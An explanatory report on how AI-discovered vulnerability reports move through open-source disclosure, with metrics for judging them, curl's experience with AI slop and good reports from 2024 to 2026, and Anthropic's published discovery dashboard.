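# AI-Found Vulnerability Reports in Open Source: Acceptance, Fixes and the Cost of False Positives

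## How a vulnerability report becomes a fix

Open-source software is software whose code anyone may read, change and reuse. It is common in commercial products. *A Deep Dive Into How Open-Source Project Maintainers Review...* (Ayala, Ngo and Garcia, 2024) cites a survey of more than 1,700 code bases from many industries, 96% of which contained open-source code. Each project has maintainers, who look after it and decide what changes in it, and many of them work unpaid. They also handle reports of vulnerabilities, which are bugs that an attacker could use to do harm, for instance to steal data or take over a machine.

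AI systems now find vulnerabilities in large numbers. Silvanovich (2026) writes in *Policy and Disclosure* that Project Zero, a Google team that hunts for vulnerabilities, reports several a week in software where it once found a few a year. The number of vulnerabilities published in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025, according to a count by The Register cited in *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026).

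The number of vulnerabilities found is a poor guide to whether people are safer. An attacker who learns of a flaw can act on it at once, but defenders benefit only after someone has fixed it and the fixed version is running on the machines people use. That takes a good deal of human work, and a finding can stall at every step.

### One flaw, from discovery to installation

CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* describes six phases: discovery, reporting, validation and prioritisation, remediation, public awareness, and deployment. CERT/CC is a US centre that mediates between the people who find flaws and the people who must fix them.

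Suppose three volunteers maintain a small library, a reusable piece of code, that opens image files, and a phone maker has built it into a photo app. Every image file starts with a header that gives the picture's width and height. The library multiplies the two to work out how many bytes of memory to reserve, and it stores the result in a 32-bit number, which can't exceed 4,294,967,295. A picture 65,536 pixels wide and 65,537 high, at one byte per pixel, needs 4,295,032,832 bytes. That is over the limit, so the stored number rolls over, like an old car's mileage counter, to 65,536. The library reserves only that many bytes, starts copying in more than four billion, and overwrites whatever is next to the reserved space. An attacker might use this to run their own code on the phone by sending its owner a crafted picture.

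An AI system reads the library's code and flags the multiplication. The company that runs the system now has a candidate, a suspected flaw that nobody has checked. The AI company Anthropic publishes a dashboard on its own discovery programme, where it counts every distinct crash or hypothesis from its model Claude as a candidate, before any triage (Anthropic, 2026). Many candidates can be dropped at this point, because a closer look shows that another part of the code already rejects such headers, or because nobody has time to look.

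If the finding survives, the company writes a report. A good report includes a reproducer, a script or input that triggers the flaw, in this case a malformed picture. The company sends the report to the private address in the project's security policy, though some projects have no such address or have one that nobody reads. OpenSSF, an industry foundation for open-source security, asks maintainers to acknowledge a report within a day or two in its *Guide to implementing a coordinated vulnerability disclosure process for open source projects*.

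The maintainers then triage the report, which means deciding whether it is real, whether it describes a vulnerability, and how serious it is. For larger projects, OpenSSF suggests a team of three to seven people with experience in security, engineering and programme management. In a project with one to five maintainers, the maintainers may be the team. Ayala and colleagues say open-source maintainers typically lack a security background, adequate funding or both. The image library's volunteers have to open the malformed picture, see what happens, and work out whether an attacker could get such a file to reach the vulnerable code. This takes hours whether or not the report turns out to be valid.

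If the report describes a real vulnerability, one of the volunteers writes a check that rejects any picture whose size does not fit. OpenSSF advises doing this in private, because an attacker could learn of the flaw from a patch being tested in public. But fewer people then see the change, so it may miss part of the problem or break something else. If no complete fix is in sight, OpenSSF suggests a partial patch that makes the attack much harder or, failing that, a public warning without a patch.

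When the volunteer merges the check into the project's main code, a fix exists, but users of the last published version do not have it. The project must release a new version and announce it. Then the phone maker has to take the new library, rebuild and test the photo app, and ship an update, which the phone's owner has to install. Willis (2025), also of Project Zero, points out that for the end user a vulnerability remains unfixed until that last step. His team found that the delay between a supplier's fix and the finished product significantly lengthens a vulnerability's life.

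That stretch has become more dangerous because attackers can use a published fix to locate the flaw. Silvanovich now considers it a reasonable, though imperfect, model to assume that attacks begin as soon as a patch is released. Greig (2026) reports in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month as AI fuels exploitation* that Google's threat researchers counted 141 exploited vulnerabilities in the first eight months of 2026, against 127 in all of 2025. They attributed the rise more to fast attacks on high-risk flaws than to a surge in attacks on flaws that vendors did not yet know about. They were more tentative about AI's role, saying that attackers may find it easier to have AI compare versions and patches than to discover something new. Rushed patches may also break things. Hendrix and Faler mention outages at Microsoft, Apple and the US Federal Aviation Administration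 in November 2026 that suggest this is happening, though a run of outages in one week is thin evidence of a general pattern.

### The verdicts a project can reach

The volunteers said yes to the oversized picture. They could have reached other verdicts on other reports.

| Verdict | Example from the image library | Usual response |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed vulnerability | A crafted picture makes the library write past its reserved memory. | Repair in private, then publish a new version and a warning |
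| Ordinary bug | Some greyscale pictures come out too dark. | Ask the reporter to file it in the public bug list |
| Real but not worth fixing | A crafted file crashes the code for a 1990s format, which is off by default and which the maintainers plan to delete. | Accept the risk and close the report |
| Duplicate | A second company's AI system finds the oversized-header flaw nine days after the first report. | Point to the earlier report and close this one |
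| Not reproducible | The attached picture opens normally on the maintainers' machines, and the reporter does not answer questions. | Close, with an invitation to reopen |
| False | The reporter complains of a missing length check, but the check is there, four lines further up. | Close |

Only the last of these is a false positive, a report of a flaw that does not exist. Maintainers call AI-written reports that are fabricated or worthless "AI slop". The best-known project affected by them is curl, a widely used tool for transferring data.

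A finder and a maintainer can reasonably disagree about whether a bug is a vulnerability. OpenSSF counts a flaw as a vulnerability if it compromises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of data or systems. A suggestion for making the software more robust does not qualify. Whether a crash qualifies depends on who can cause it and who is affected. If a bad file crashes the editing program of the person who opened it, the crash is a nuisance. If a stranger can use the same file to take down a photo-sharing site for everybody, most projects would call the flaw a vulnerability. An AI system that sees only a library's code may be unable to determine which situation applies to the library's users.

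Other lists of verdicts classify reports differently, which makes counts hard to compare. HackerOne runs a platform where organisations receive and pay for vulnerability reports. Its *Report States* defines "informative" reports as those with valid information that needs no action, including risks the organisation has decided to accept. A report also closes as informative if it has waited more than 30 days for missing details from its author. A count of informative reports can therefore include both real flaws and claims that nobody reproduced.

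### Coordinated disclosure and its deadlines

The private handling of the image flaw follows a convention called coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the maintainer first and publishes after a fix or a deadline. GitHub's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) for open source projects* (2022) explains that publishing before a patch exists could expose users to attack. The convention includes a deadline because, according to OpenSSF, many suppliers left their users exposed without one.

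The usual deadline for fixing a vulnerability before its details are published has been 90 days, which is among the longer limits. CERT/CC publishes after 45 days, with a few exceptions, and a mailing list for distributors of open-source operating systems allows at most 14 days. Google Project Zero (2019) describes the best-known version of the 90-day rule. If a fix reached users within 90 days of the report, Project Zero published the details 30 days after the fix. Otherwise, it published them at the deadline.

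AI has pushed finders to shorten these periods. On 13 November 2026 Project Zero dropped the extra 30 days, and it now publishes 90 days after the report whether or not a fix exists. That limit falls to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028. On 16 November 2026, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cut the company's window from 90 days to 30 for high and critical flaws and 45 for the rest, for reports sent from 1 January 2027. Both organisations argue that flaws no longer stay secret for long, because if one model can find a flaw, another is likely to find it too. Anthropic writes that it is seeing more of these rediscoveries but gives no figure.

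Suppose the three volunteers release their fix 40 days after the report. The details would have come out on day 70 under Project Zero's old rule, and would come out on day 90 under the present one. Under the 2028 rule they would come out on day 30, and attackers could read about the flaw for ten days before the fix is released. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* allows more time, since a maintainer who is making progress may ask for 14 more days, which would just cover this case.

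Vendors told Project Zero that too sudden a change would harm users in this way. They also feared that it would lead companies to handle reports with a deadline before more serious ones that had none, and that some companies would stop trying because they saw no chance of meeting the limit. For these reasons, Project Zero lowers the limit in steps.

Once a patch is out, Anthropic generally waits 30 days before publishing full technical details, so that users have time to update. Silvanovich considers such a delay pointless when attackers can work out the flaw from the patch, and harmful if it makes people feel safe. OpenSSF's position is closer to Silvanovich's, since it holds that withholding details gains a few days at most.

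### Severity, CVE records and bounties

Finders and maintainers usually grade a vulnerability as low, medium, high or critical, often based on a score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). *Vulnerability Metrics*, from the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), gives the ranges for current CVSS versions as up to 3.9 for low, 4.0 to 6.9 for medium, 7.0 to 8.9 for high, and 9.0 or above for critical. The NVD adds that the score does not measure risk. The image flaw would get the same base score in a phone that opens pictures from strangers and in a factory camera that opens only its own.

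Severity is also a matter of judgement, and assessments differ. Anthropic's dashboard can record three ratings of the same finding, from Claude, an outside security firm and the maintainer. When Anthropic and a maintainer disagree, the company generally defers to the maintainer. Project Zero does not factor severity into its deadlines, reasoning that a flaw's severity does not affect how likely attackers are to find it.

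Once the volunteers have confirmed the flaw, they will probably request a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Each catalogued vulnerability has one record, so everyone can be sure they are discussing the same flaw. The US cybersecurity agency CISA sponsors the catalogue and the nonprofit MITRE runs it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *European Cybersecurity Agency ENISA Seeks Top-Tier Status in CVE Program*. Most entries are written by CVE Numbering Authorities, organisations allowed to issue CVE numbers within an agreed scope. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, puts their number at more than 500.

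GitHub, which hosts many open-source projects, is one of these authorities. It also lets maintainers create security advisories, which serve as private workspaces while they write the fix and as public notices afterwards. Each advisory has its own identifier and can exist without a CVE, so counting CVEs can miss some discoveries. The count can also rise without new discoveries. GitHub issued 4,313 CVEs in the first four months of 2026, up from 785 a year earlier, but jgamblin (2026), in *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update*, attributes the jump to a larger team and a campaign to give CVE numbers to older advisories. Some of the growth in the catalogue therefore comes from vulnerabilities that were already known.

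A CVE is also a credential for the finder, who sometimes earns a bug bounty as well, a reward that the project, a sponsor or a platform pays for a valid report. Ayala and colleagues studied maintainers who had received reports through bounty programmes, mostly on the huntr platform, using two surveys of 51 and 90 people and 17 interviews. The maintainers valued private disclosure highly. Their biggest difficulties were reporters who cared more about money or CVEs than about security, and the pressure to review reports. The researchers gathered their data between January and May 2024, so these incentives were already a problem about two years before the 2026 surge in AI discoveries.

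### Four measures and one batch of reports

Published success rates for AI findings can differ enormously without anyone having made a mistake, because they answer different questions.

The reviewer-validated rate is the share of checked findings that the finder's own staff or hired reviewers judge real. Anthropic publishes one as its "true positive rate", and counts duplicates and flaws that the project will not fix as true positives. The rate is a fair test of whether a model finds real flaws, but a weak test of whether the project needed the reports.

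The maintainer confirmation rate is the share of reports a project accepts as vulnerabilities, out of those it has judged. A reply does not count as acceptance. On Anthropic's dashboard, "acknowledged" means only that the maintainer has responded.

The fix rate is the share of reported findings that the project has fixed by a given date. Time to fix is the time from a report's arrival to its fix, and a figure for it is hard to interpret unless readers know whether it ends when the maintainers merged the fix or when they released it.

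Suppose the company sends the image library's volunteer maintainers 100 reports and pays a security firm to review the same 100. The firm judges 90 real. After three months, the maintainers have reviewed 80 and have not opened the other 20. Among the 80, they found 12 vulnerabilities, 30 ordinary bugs, 14 flaws not worth fixing, 12 duplicates, 4 reports they could not reproduce and 8 that were false. They have merged fixes for 10 of the vulnerabilities and have not started on the ordinary bugs.

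| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer-validated rate | 90 real in the firm's view ÷ 100 checked | 90% |
| Maintainer confirmation rate | 12 accepted as vulnerabilities ÷ 80 judged | 15% |
| Fix rate | 10 fixes ÷ 100 reported | 10% |

The firm and the volunteers hardly disagree about the facts. Of the 80 reports that both have judged, the firm rejected the same 8 that the volunteers found false, and it reproduced the 4 that the volunteers could not. Nearly all of the drop from 90% to 15% comes from ordinary bugs, tolerable flaws and duplicates, which are real, so stricter checks for false reports would have made little difference here. If the company had held back the 10 reports that the firm rejected (the 8 false ones and 2 of those still unopened), the confirmation rate would have been 17% (12 of 72) and the fix rate 11% (10 of 90). The same filter would have made a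 large difference in a batch made up mostly of fabricated reports.

The fix rate is 10%, but dividing the 10 fixes by the 12 accepted vulnerabilities would give a more flattering 83%. The fix rate can also mislead. If the volunteers repair the 30 ordinary bugs next month, it will rise to 40%, even though no more vulnerabilities will have been fixed. An average time to fix for the 10 repaired vulnerabilities leaves out the two still open, which may well be the hardest. A merged change already counts as a fix, so the rate would be 10% even if no phone had yet received the new photo app.

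## The curl project's record, 2024 to 2026

curl, the data-transfer tool, runs in phones, cars, televisions and game consoles. Daniel Stenberg, who founded the project and still leads it, has published figures on its vulnerability reports for years. The disclosure policy of curl also commits the project to making every report public once the team has dealt with it, including the bad ones. Outsiders can therefore follow what happened to one project's inbox as AI improved.

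Stenberg (2025) wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* that about 5% of the reports curl received in the first half of 2025 described real vulnerabilities and about 20% were AI slop. In November 2026 an Anthropic service sent curl 45 suspected vulnerabilities in a single email. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg counts 41 of them as real problems, but only five as vulnerabilities.

The curl project rejected most vulnerability reports even before chatbots were widely used. *This busy-loop is not a security issue* (Stenberg, 2022) reports that the project accepted 17 of the 129 reports (13%) it received in the two years to March 2022. The project began paying bounties in 2019 and received 520 reports in the programme's first six years. Stenberg's *Updated bug bounty stats, six years in* lists 78 of these as vulnerabilities (15%), 104 as ordinary bugs and 11 as reports the team had tagged as AI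 slop. A confirmation rate of about 15% is therefore the baseline for later figures. In January 2024, Stenberg described the first AI-written false reports in *The I in LLM stands for intelligence*, but still wrote that rubbish reports had never been a big problem.

### Fabricated reports and the end of the bounty

In May 2025, a reporter using the name evilginx (2025) sent the curl project a report titled *HTTP/3 Stream Dependency Cycle Exploit*. HTTP/3 is the newest version of the protocol that browsers use to fetch web pages, and one HTTP/3 connection carries many streams of data at once. The report described a malicious server that declares that streams 3 and 7 depend on each other. This loop would supposedly make curl corrupt its own memory, which might let the server run code on the victim's machine.

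The report came with code for the malicious server, a script to launch the attack and a rule for spotting it in network traffic. It also included output from GDB, a tool programmers use to pause a running program and inspect its memory. The output showed a crash in the function ngtcp2_http3_handle_priority_frame and a processor register containing 0x4141414141414141. 41 is the hexadecimal code for the letter A, which the server script sends in long runs. Analysts look for a register filled this way because it suggests that the attacker's data has ended up somewhere only the program should write.

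The function named in the report does not exist in curl. The crash does not happen either, and the GDB session and register contents were invented, according to Stenberg's slides for *Open Source Security in spite of AI* (2026), a talk he gave at FOSDEM, a conference for open-source developers. He said in the talk that he had wasted far too much time on the report, according to Brockmeier's *Open source security in spite of AI* (2026). A text search for the function's name would have quickly exposed the invention, but a maintainer has to suspect an invention before looking for one, and this report had most of the features of careful work.

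Stenberg soon announced that curl would instantly ban anyone who sent in slop. In the same statement, which Willison (2025) quoted on 6 May, he said that the project had yet to see a single valid security report made with AI help.

At FOSDEM, Stenberg estimated that the share of reports describing a real security flaw had fallen from one in six to one in 20 or 30. Most of this fall must have come from bad reports that the team did not recognise as slop. In mid-2025, the team recognised 20% of reports as slop, and without them the confirmation rate would have been about 6% instead of 5%. Stenberg wrote at the time that "human slop" was growing too, and that he often suspected AI was behind it but could not tell. His FOSDEM slides put slop at 30 to 70% of submissions and warn that the exact rate is hard to assess. Because a count of slop at curl includes only what the maintainers could recognise,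 the confirmation rate is the more reliable figure.

The team made reporters declare whether they had used AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. It also banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped a little. Stenberg came to believe that people were submitting these reports for the money, since curl paid $500 for a low-severity flaw and up to $10,000 for a critical one. By July 2025 the bounty programme had paid out over $90,000 and brought in 81 genuine vulnerabilities, and ending it might drive away some skilled researchers. The project still ended it on 1 February 2026, and moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub at the same time.

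AI tools were already finding real flaws in curl during the months when slop was at its worst. Two AI code analysers, ZeroPath and Aisle, listed a total of 809 possible issues. By October 2025 the maintainers had reviewed them all and fixed about 15%, or roughly 120, as Stenberg wrote in his weekly email, *Daniel's week*, of 17 October 2025. These were problems of every kind, not just vulnerabilities. On 13 December 2025 he wrote that curl had three vulnerabilities waiting for publication, all found with AI-powered tools. Over the next week, twelve reports arrived through HackerOne and the team confirmed none of them, according to his email of 20 December.

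Stenberg said at FOSDEM that the problem is humans, who can now produce a report with almost no effort and often do not check it. The autumn's experience fits that explanation, since the people behind the long lists kept working with the maintainers, while strangers on HackerOne often just pasted a chatbot's answers into the conversation.

### The reports come back, and they are good

Fewer reports arrived in February, but Stenberg wrote in *Daniel's week* of 12 February 2026 that he did not yet trust the drop and that slop had already turned up in the new inbox. GitHub also turned out to be a poor place to handle reports. *curl security moves again* (Stenberg, 2026) lists fifteen shortcomings, including that the team could not publish reports it had rejected, discuss a report without the reporter seeing it, or label slop for its statistics. On 1 March curl went back to HackerOne, still without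 a bounty, and Stenberg wondered whether the move would bring more slop again.

Stenberg (2026) reports in *High-Quality Chaos* that by late April 2026 the curl team was confirming 15 to 16% of reports, at about double the 2025 volume, and slop was no longer a problem. Almost every report involved AI to some degree. He could tell from the wording and from the very detailed duplicates, which people were unlikely to have written by hand.

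The work did not get lighter when the confirmation rate recovered. In the first half of 2025, curl received about two reports a week, so a 5% confirmation rate meant one vulnerability every ten weeks. On 18 April 2026, Stenberg noted that a report was arriving every 20 hours on average, which is more than eight a week. At a 15% confirmation rate, that means more than one vulnerability a week and about seven reports a week that were not vulnerabilities, up from about two.

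Many of the seven were still useful because they pointed to ordinary bugs or, in several cases, to unclear documentation, according to *Daniel's week* of 11 April 2026. The team sometimes found it hard to tell a vulnerability from an ordinary bug. One Friday in April, Stenberg confirmed a seventh vulnerability for the coming release, then withdrew the confirmation after deciding it was just a bug.

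In May 2026, curl received 18 reports within 24 hours, on a public holiday. Stenberg wrote on 18 May that two years earlier, it had taken two months to receive that many. Later that month he put the average at more than one a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. In *The pressure*, Stenberg (2026) describes spending almost all his days on the reports. He was working more than his usual 50 hours a week, and his wife had voiced concern about his hours for the first time. Twelve vulnerabilities were waiting for the next release, a record for the project, and the number had risen to 18 by 12 June 2026.

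Every vulnerability found in curl in the last few years was of low or medium severity, and the most recent high-severity one dated from October 2023. Stenberg could therefore say in the same post that curl was getting better and that he was concerned for his teammates.

### A month without reports

In *curl summer of bliss* (2026), Stenberg announced that curl would not accept vulnerability reports from 1 July until the morning of 3 August. The team closed the HackerOne form and ignored email to its security address, but paying support customers kept their service. On 20 June 2026, he reported that the libexpat, ImageMagick and OctoPrint projects had decided to do the same.

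The maintainers felt relief within days, Stenberg (2026) writes in *What the bliss taught us*. They reviewed waiting features, returned to neglected parts of the code, improved the documentation and took time off. Stenberg calls the pause possibly the project's best decision in a long while. Because curl issues CVE numbers, it is supposed to respond within 72 hours in some critical cases. Stenberg had accepted the risk of breaking that rule, but no such case came up.

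He also points out that no commercial user bought a support contract to be covered during the pause, and concludes that they were not worried. He may be right, but companies that don't know they depend on curl wouldn't have bought one either.

The feared surge of reports in August did not come. Seven reports arrived in the first week, one of them a low-severity vulnerability, according to *Daniel's week* from August 2026. At May's rate, the team would have received more than 30 reports during the 33-day pause, including perhaps five vulnerabilities. Seven reports is normal for a week, so most of the reports that would have come in July did not arrive when the form reopened. Some may have come later, since by 5 September 2026 the team again had a long queue, mostly from Aisle. Others may never have been written because nobody ran the scans, and any flaws those scans would have found stayed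 in the code longer. Stenberg wrote that he did not yet know whether attackers had gained anything, but that he would be surprised if they had. The pause clearly helped the maintainers, at least by their own account, and any harm to users is unknown but probably small.

curl announced ten CVEs with its early September release and prepared 22 for its 14 October release, as Stenberg (2026) wrote in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*. The project had published 188 CVEs by 11 May, and its running count implies a total of about 237 by mid-October. About a fifth of all the vulnerabilities known in curl's almost thirty years therefore became public in those five months.

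### Minor vulnerabilities in the open

Since 26 October 2026, curl has kept only reports of high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities private. It asks people to report low- and medium-severity ones as public issues on GitHub, which gives up the secrecy that coordinated disclosure requires. The maintainers merge a fix for these as soon as it works, but users of the released version may wait several more weeks for it.

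Stenberg presents the change as a survival measure. It lets other people share the work, though each report still takes as much work as before. He also hopes the change will lead to better fixes. Whenever curl announces vulnerabilities, researchers now run the fixes through AI models to look for similar mistakes that the maintainers missed, and he would like them to do that before the release. He had considered dismissing low-severity reports, but anyone can appeal against a refusal to issue a CVE, and another authority will then issue one if the flaw is real.

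Stenberg admits that attackers get a slightly longer window. He argues that these flaws do little harm, and that reporters practically never understate severity, so a serious flaw is unlikely to end up in public by mistake. This argument is weakened by curl's severity grades, which ignore how people use the software because the team does not know. Stenberg (2026) acknowledges this in *a CVE dispute* and adds that affected users may rate a problem differently. A flaw that needs a rare combination of options is minor for most users but may be serious for a company whose product relies on that combination.

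### Two tests of Anthropic's models

In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to its model Mythos because it considered the model dangerously good at finding security flaws. Someone with access then ran it on about 178,000 lines of curl's code, and the maintainers received the results on 6 May. The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026), in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, found the word amusing because only the AI had confirmed them. After some hours of work, the team accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability and judged another to be an ordinary bug.

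Stenberg counts the other three as false positives. Unlike the invented HTTP/3 crash, they described real shortcomings that curl's documentation already describes for programmers. The report also listed about twenty bugs that it did not present as vulnerabilities, and hardly any of those entries were wrong.

He concluded that the hype around Mythos had been primarily marketing. In the previous eight to ten months, other AI tools had led to between two and three hundred fixes and probably a dozen or more CVEs. But as he acknowledges, those tools had searched the code while it still contained the easier bugs. The scan therefore makes Mythos look worse than it is and provides little evidence of how it compares with them. In June a security engineer from Trail of Bits, presumably using OpenAI's models, spent a week on the same code and reported 22 issues, of which curl had by then confirmed one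 as a vulnerability.

The second test began on 5 November, when OSS Scanner, an Anthropic service that scans important open-source projects, sent its 45 findings. It had rated one as medium severity and 44 as low. The maintainers accepted five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, and three were not bugs. The remaining finding misidentified correct code in curl as a flaw, and its proposed change would have created the vulnerability it described.

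| curl's verdict | Reports from the public, 2026 | Mythos, May | OSS Scanner, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 15–16% (in April) | 1 of 5 | 5 of 45 (11%) |
| Ordinary bug | about 43% | 1 of 5 | 36 of 45 (80%) |
| Neither | the rest | 3 of 5 | 4 of 45 (9%) |

OSS Scanner was right that a problem existed 91% of the time, compared with a little under 60% for reports from the public (the sum of the figures in the table). Part of that gap probably comes from duplicates, which are common when many people run the same tools and rare in one batch from one sender. The scanner did badly at identifying which problems were vulnerabilities. About one in eight of the real problems it found was a vulnerability, compared with roughly one in four for the public's reports.

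The maintainers had raised their bar in the meantime, which complicates the comparison. They now class a flaw as an ordinary bug if the circumstances that trigger it seem too unlikely, where they might once have called it a low-severity vulnerability. If they had counted just two more of the 36 bugs as vulnerabilities under the old bar, the confirmation rate would have been 16%, the same as in April. The stricter bar is less likely to explain the share of ordinary bugs, since the maintainers would have had to reclassify 17 of the 36 to bring it down to 43%. The new bar may therefore account for the scanner's low confirmation rate, but the scanner probably does tend to report ordinary bugs as vulnerabilities.

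Eleven of the reported bugs were still waiting for a fix when Stenberg wrote about the test. He found the flaws so trivial that he might reconsider taking part if this continued. Yet in September an Anthropic researcher had used the same service to find CVE-2026-92392, which is not among the 45. It was curl's first high-severity vulnerability in three years and could, in rare conditions, let a malicious server run code on a user's machine. Finding it may well have mattered more to users than finding the five low-severity ones together, but a confirmation rate counts each confirmed vulnerability equally.

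It is also a reason not to treat the Mythos scan's short list of findings as good evidence that little is left to find. The scan reported no memory-safety flaws, the class CVE-2026-92392 belongs to. If that flaw was already in the code in May, the scan missed it.

### Stenberg's present view

Stenberg now says that slop has been practically gone since spring 2026. In mid-August he mentioned a single case, a reporter whom an AI had grossly misled. He is now more troubled by the number of good reports. A fabricated report needs no further work once somebody has seen through it, but a real bug has to be studied even if the fix is usually quick. Studying a well-argued report takes hours to days per issue, according to his slides for *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026).

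He has two main complaints about the reports. They are far too long, often hundreds of lines that explain the same thing several times, and he would like a human to write the first paragraph. More importantly, the models are bad at telling a bug from a vulnerability, though he adds that human reporters are too. The models come up with combinations of options that do something unexpected but that no real program is likely to use. But AI has made it much easier to get reproducers, which used to be a hard part of a reporter's job.

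Curl's disclosure policy shows some of what a model would have to know. Much other software would treat a crash caused by a malicious server as a vulnerability, but curl will probably reject it, because such a server can already do similar harm by stalling or sending enormous amounts of data, and programs that use curl have to cope with that anyway. The project also rejects small memory leaks, loops that keep the processor busy but eventually end, flaws in its test code, and most problems that arise only when a programmer uses curl in a way the documentation warns against. A model could read these public rules, but it would be harder to judge whether anybody uses a strange combination of options, and even curl's maintainers have to guess at that.

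Many people who object to AI on ethical grounds tell Stenberg to ignore the reports. He answers that the reports describe real flaws, which endanger users whoever or whatever found them, so ignoring them would be a disservice to users, or even a betrayal. The project also has a reputation to protect, and some of its members sell support contracts that oblige them to deliver secure releases. Attackers can run the same tools, so they may exploit flaws that the maintainers ignore.

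The curl project ignored all reports for a month, and by Stenberg's account it went fine. This supports the view that most reports can wait a few weeks, which is unsurprising because most of the flaws are minor. It does not support discarding reports because an AI wrote them, since the pause had an end date and people could send their findings in August. Had curl discarded AI-written reports in the autumn, it would have lost the report of CVE-2026-92392.

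### What else changed at curl

The shift from slop to good reports came within weeks of two decisions by the project, one about its reporting platform and the other to end its bounty. The platform doesn't explain the shift, because HackerOne received both the slop of 2025 and the good reports of 2026. Ending the bounty probably drove off some people who hoped for quick money, but it cannot explain the rise in good reports, since it removed one reason for sending them. More people using better AI tools can explain that rise.

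Other projects' experience points the same way. At FOSDEM, someone whose project had never offered a bounty described a 600% increase in bad reports, so slop can increase without a reward. In April, people from 27 other projects told Stenberg that they too were getting many more good reports, though he calls his poll unscientific and it reached people who follow him. Still, unless all those projects changed their rules in the same months, something other than curl's bounty contributed to the increase. Nobody knows how much of curl's slop would have gone away if the bounty had stayed in place.

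curl is also an unusual project to learn from. The Mythos report itself describes it as one of the most "fuzzed and audited" C codebases in existence (fuzzing means bombarding a program with random input to see what breaks). In a project that nobody has examined so closely, the same tools would probably find more vulnerabilities, and more serious ones. Stenberg expects as much of any project that has not yet used them. But curl is better equipped than most to deal with what they find, since it has a full-time lead developer, a security team of seven and the authority to issue its own CVEs, while the median open-source project, by his estimate, has one maintainer. Its record therefore probably understates both how much AI can find elsewhere and how much trouble the reports can cause there.

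Later figures will be harder to compare with these, because the bar is stricter and the October rule has split the reports between two places. When someone sends a low- or medium-severity flaw to HackerOne, the team now closes the report as "informative" and asks the reporter to resubmit it on GitHub. Some of these reports will turn out to describe vulnerabilities, so curl's confirmation rate on HackerOne alone will fall sharply after October 2026, even if the reports are as good as before.

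## What AI discovery programmes publish about their findings

curl's maintainers could judge only what reached their own inbox. The companies that run AI discovery programmes send findings to hundreds of projects, and some publish counts of what happened next. Those counts cover far more software than one project's record, but the company decides what to count and when to update it.

In *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Patrick Garrity calls Anthropic the first organisation to do this publicly enough for outsiders to examine it. Garrity is a researcher at VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, and he has audited Anthropic's figures several times.

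Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026, and the name covers two separate sets of findings. The first comes from about 50 partner organisations that use the restricted model Mythos Preview to search their own software. By 22 May, these partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The second comes from Anthropic's own scans of open-source projects. Anthropic's public dashboard covers only the second set.

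### From 37,966 candidates to 629 patches

The table compares the first version of Anthropic's dashboard, published on 22 May (Anthropic, 2026), with the 2 November update (Anthropic, 2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) still quoted the November totals at the end of that month.

| Stage | 22 May | 2 November | Percentages are of |
|---|---|---|---|
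| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 | |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 (8.3%) | 6,376 (16.8%) | candidates |
| Judged real by the firms | 1,726 (90.8%) | 6,009 (94.2%) | findings reviewed |
| Reported after review | 467 | 1,862 | |
| Reported without review | 1,129 | 3,225 | |
| All reports | 1,596 (6.9%) | 5,087 (13.4%) | candidates |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 (90.9%) | 3,635 (71.5%) | all reports |
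| Patched | 97 (6.1%) | 629 (12.4%) | all reports |

Anthropic describes a reported finding as "disclosed". Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, explained to a security mailing list that this means the maintainers have the report but the public does not.

Not every finding goes through every stage. Six security firms hired by Anthropic reproduce a finding, decide whether it is real and how severe it is, and write the report. But 63% of the reports went straight to maintainers without this review. In May, Anthropic said it did this when maintainers asked for it. The November dashboard lists such requests as one case among others, so some projects may have received unreviewed reports without asking for them. Of the 1,129 reports that Anthropic had sent straight to maintainers by May, Claude rated only 175 as high or critical.

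Anthropic describes human review as the step that limits its pace, but hiring more reviewers would not be enough to clear the backlog of unreported findings. The firms have judged 6,009 findings real, and this review has led to only 1,862 reports. Some of the other 4,147 will be duplicates of flaws the projects already knew about, which need no report. Anthropic says it lacks the capacity to report many of the rest, and some maintainers have asked it to slow down.

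The queue is growing. In June, Garrity estimated that Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to work through its candidates at its pace until then, assuming that no more arrived. Between 22 May and 2 November, Claude produced about 91 new candidates a day, while the total number of reports rose by about 21 a day. The number of candidates that had not become reports rose from about 21,400 to 32,900. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), published on 8 October, gave totals of over 29,000 candidates and about 6,000 reviewed. Less than four weeks later, there were almost 9,000 more candidates and a few hundred more reviews.

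The maintainers' fix rate doubled from 6.1% to 12.4%, but the number of reported findings without a patch tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. Unanswered reports rose tenfold, from 145 to 1,452. Anthropic links the number of replies to the volume of reports that maintainers now receive from all sources.

The fix rate also depends on when Anthropic sends its reports. On 26 August it had recorded 421 patches, and its public ledger listed 2,298 findings as reported or fixed. If that was the full number of reports, the fix rate was about 18%. It fell to 12% by November, even though maintainers patched another 208 findings, because the company more than doubled its reports in those ten weeks and many of the new ones were too recent to have been fixed.

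Dividing the number of patches by the total number of candidates gives 1.7%. Garrity used this method in September when he wrote that maintainers had fixed 0.8% of Glasswing's findings. The percentage shows how little of what Anthropic has found has benefited users so far. It is not a fair measure of the quality of the findings or of the maintainers' work, because maintainers cannot fix a flaw that Anthropic has not yet reported.

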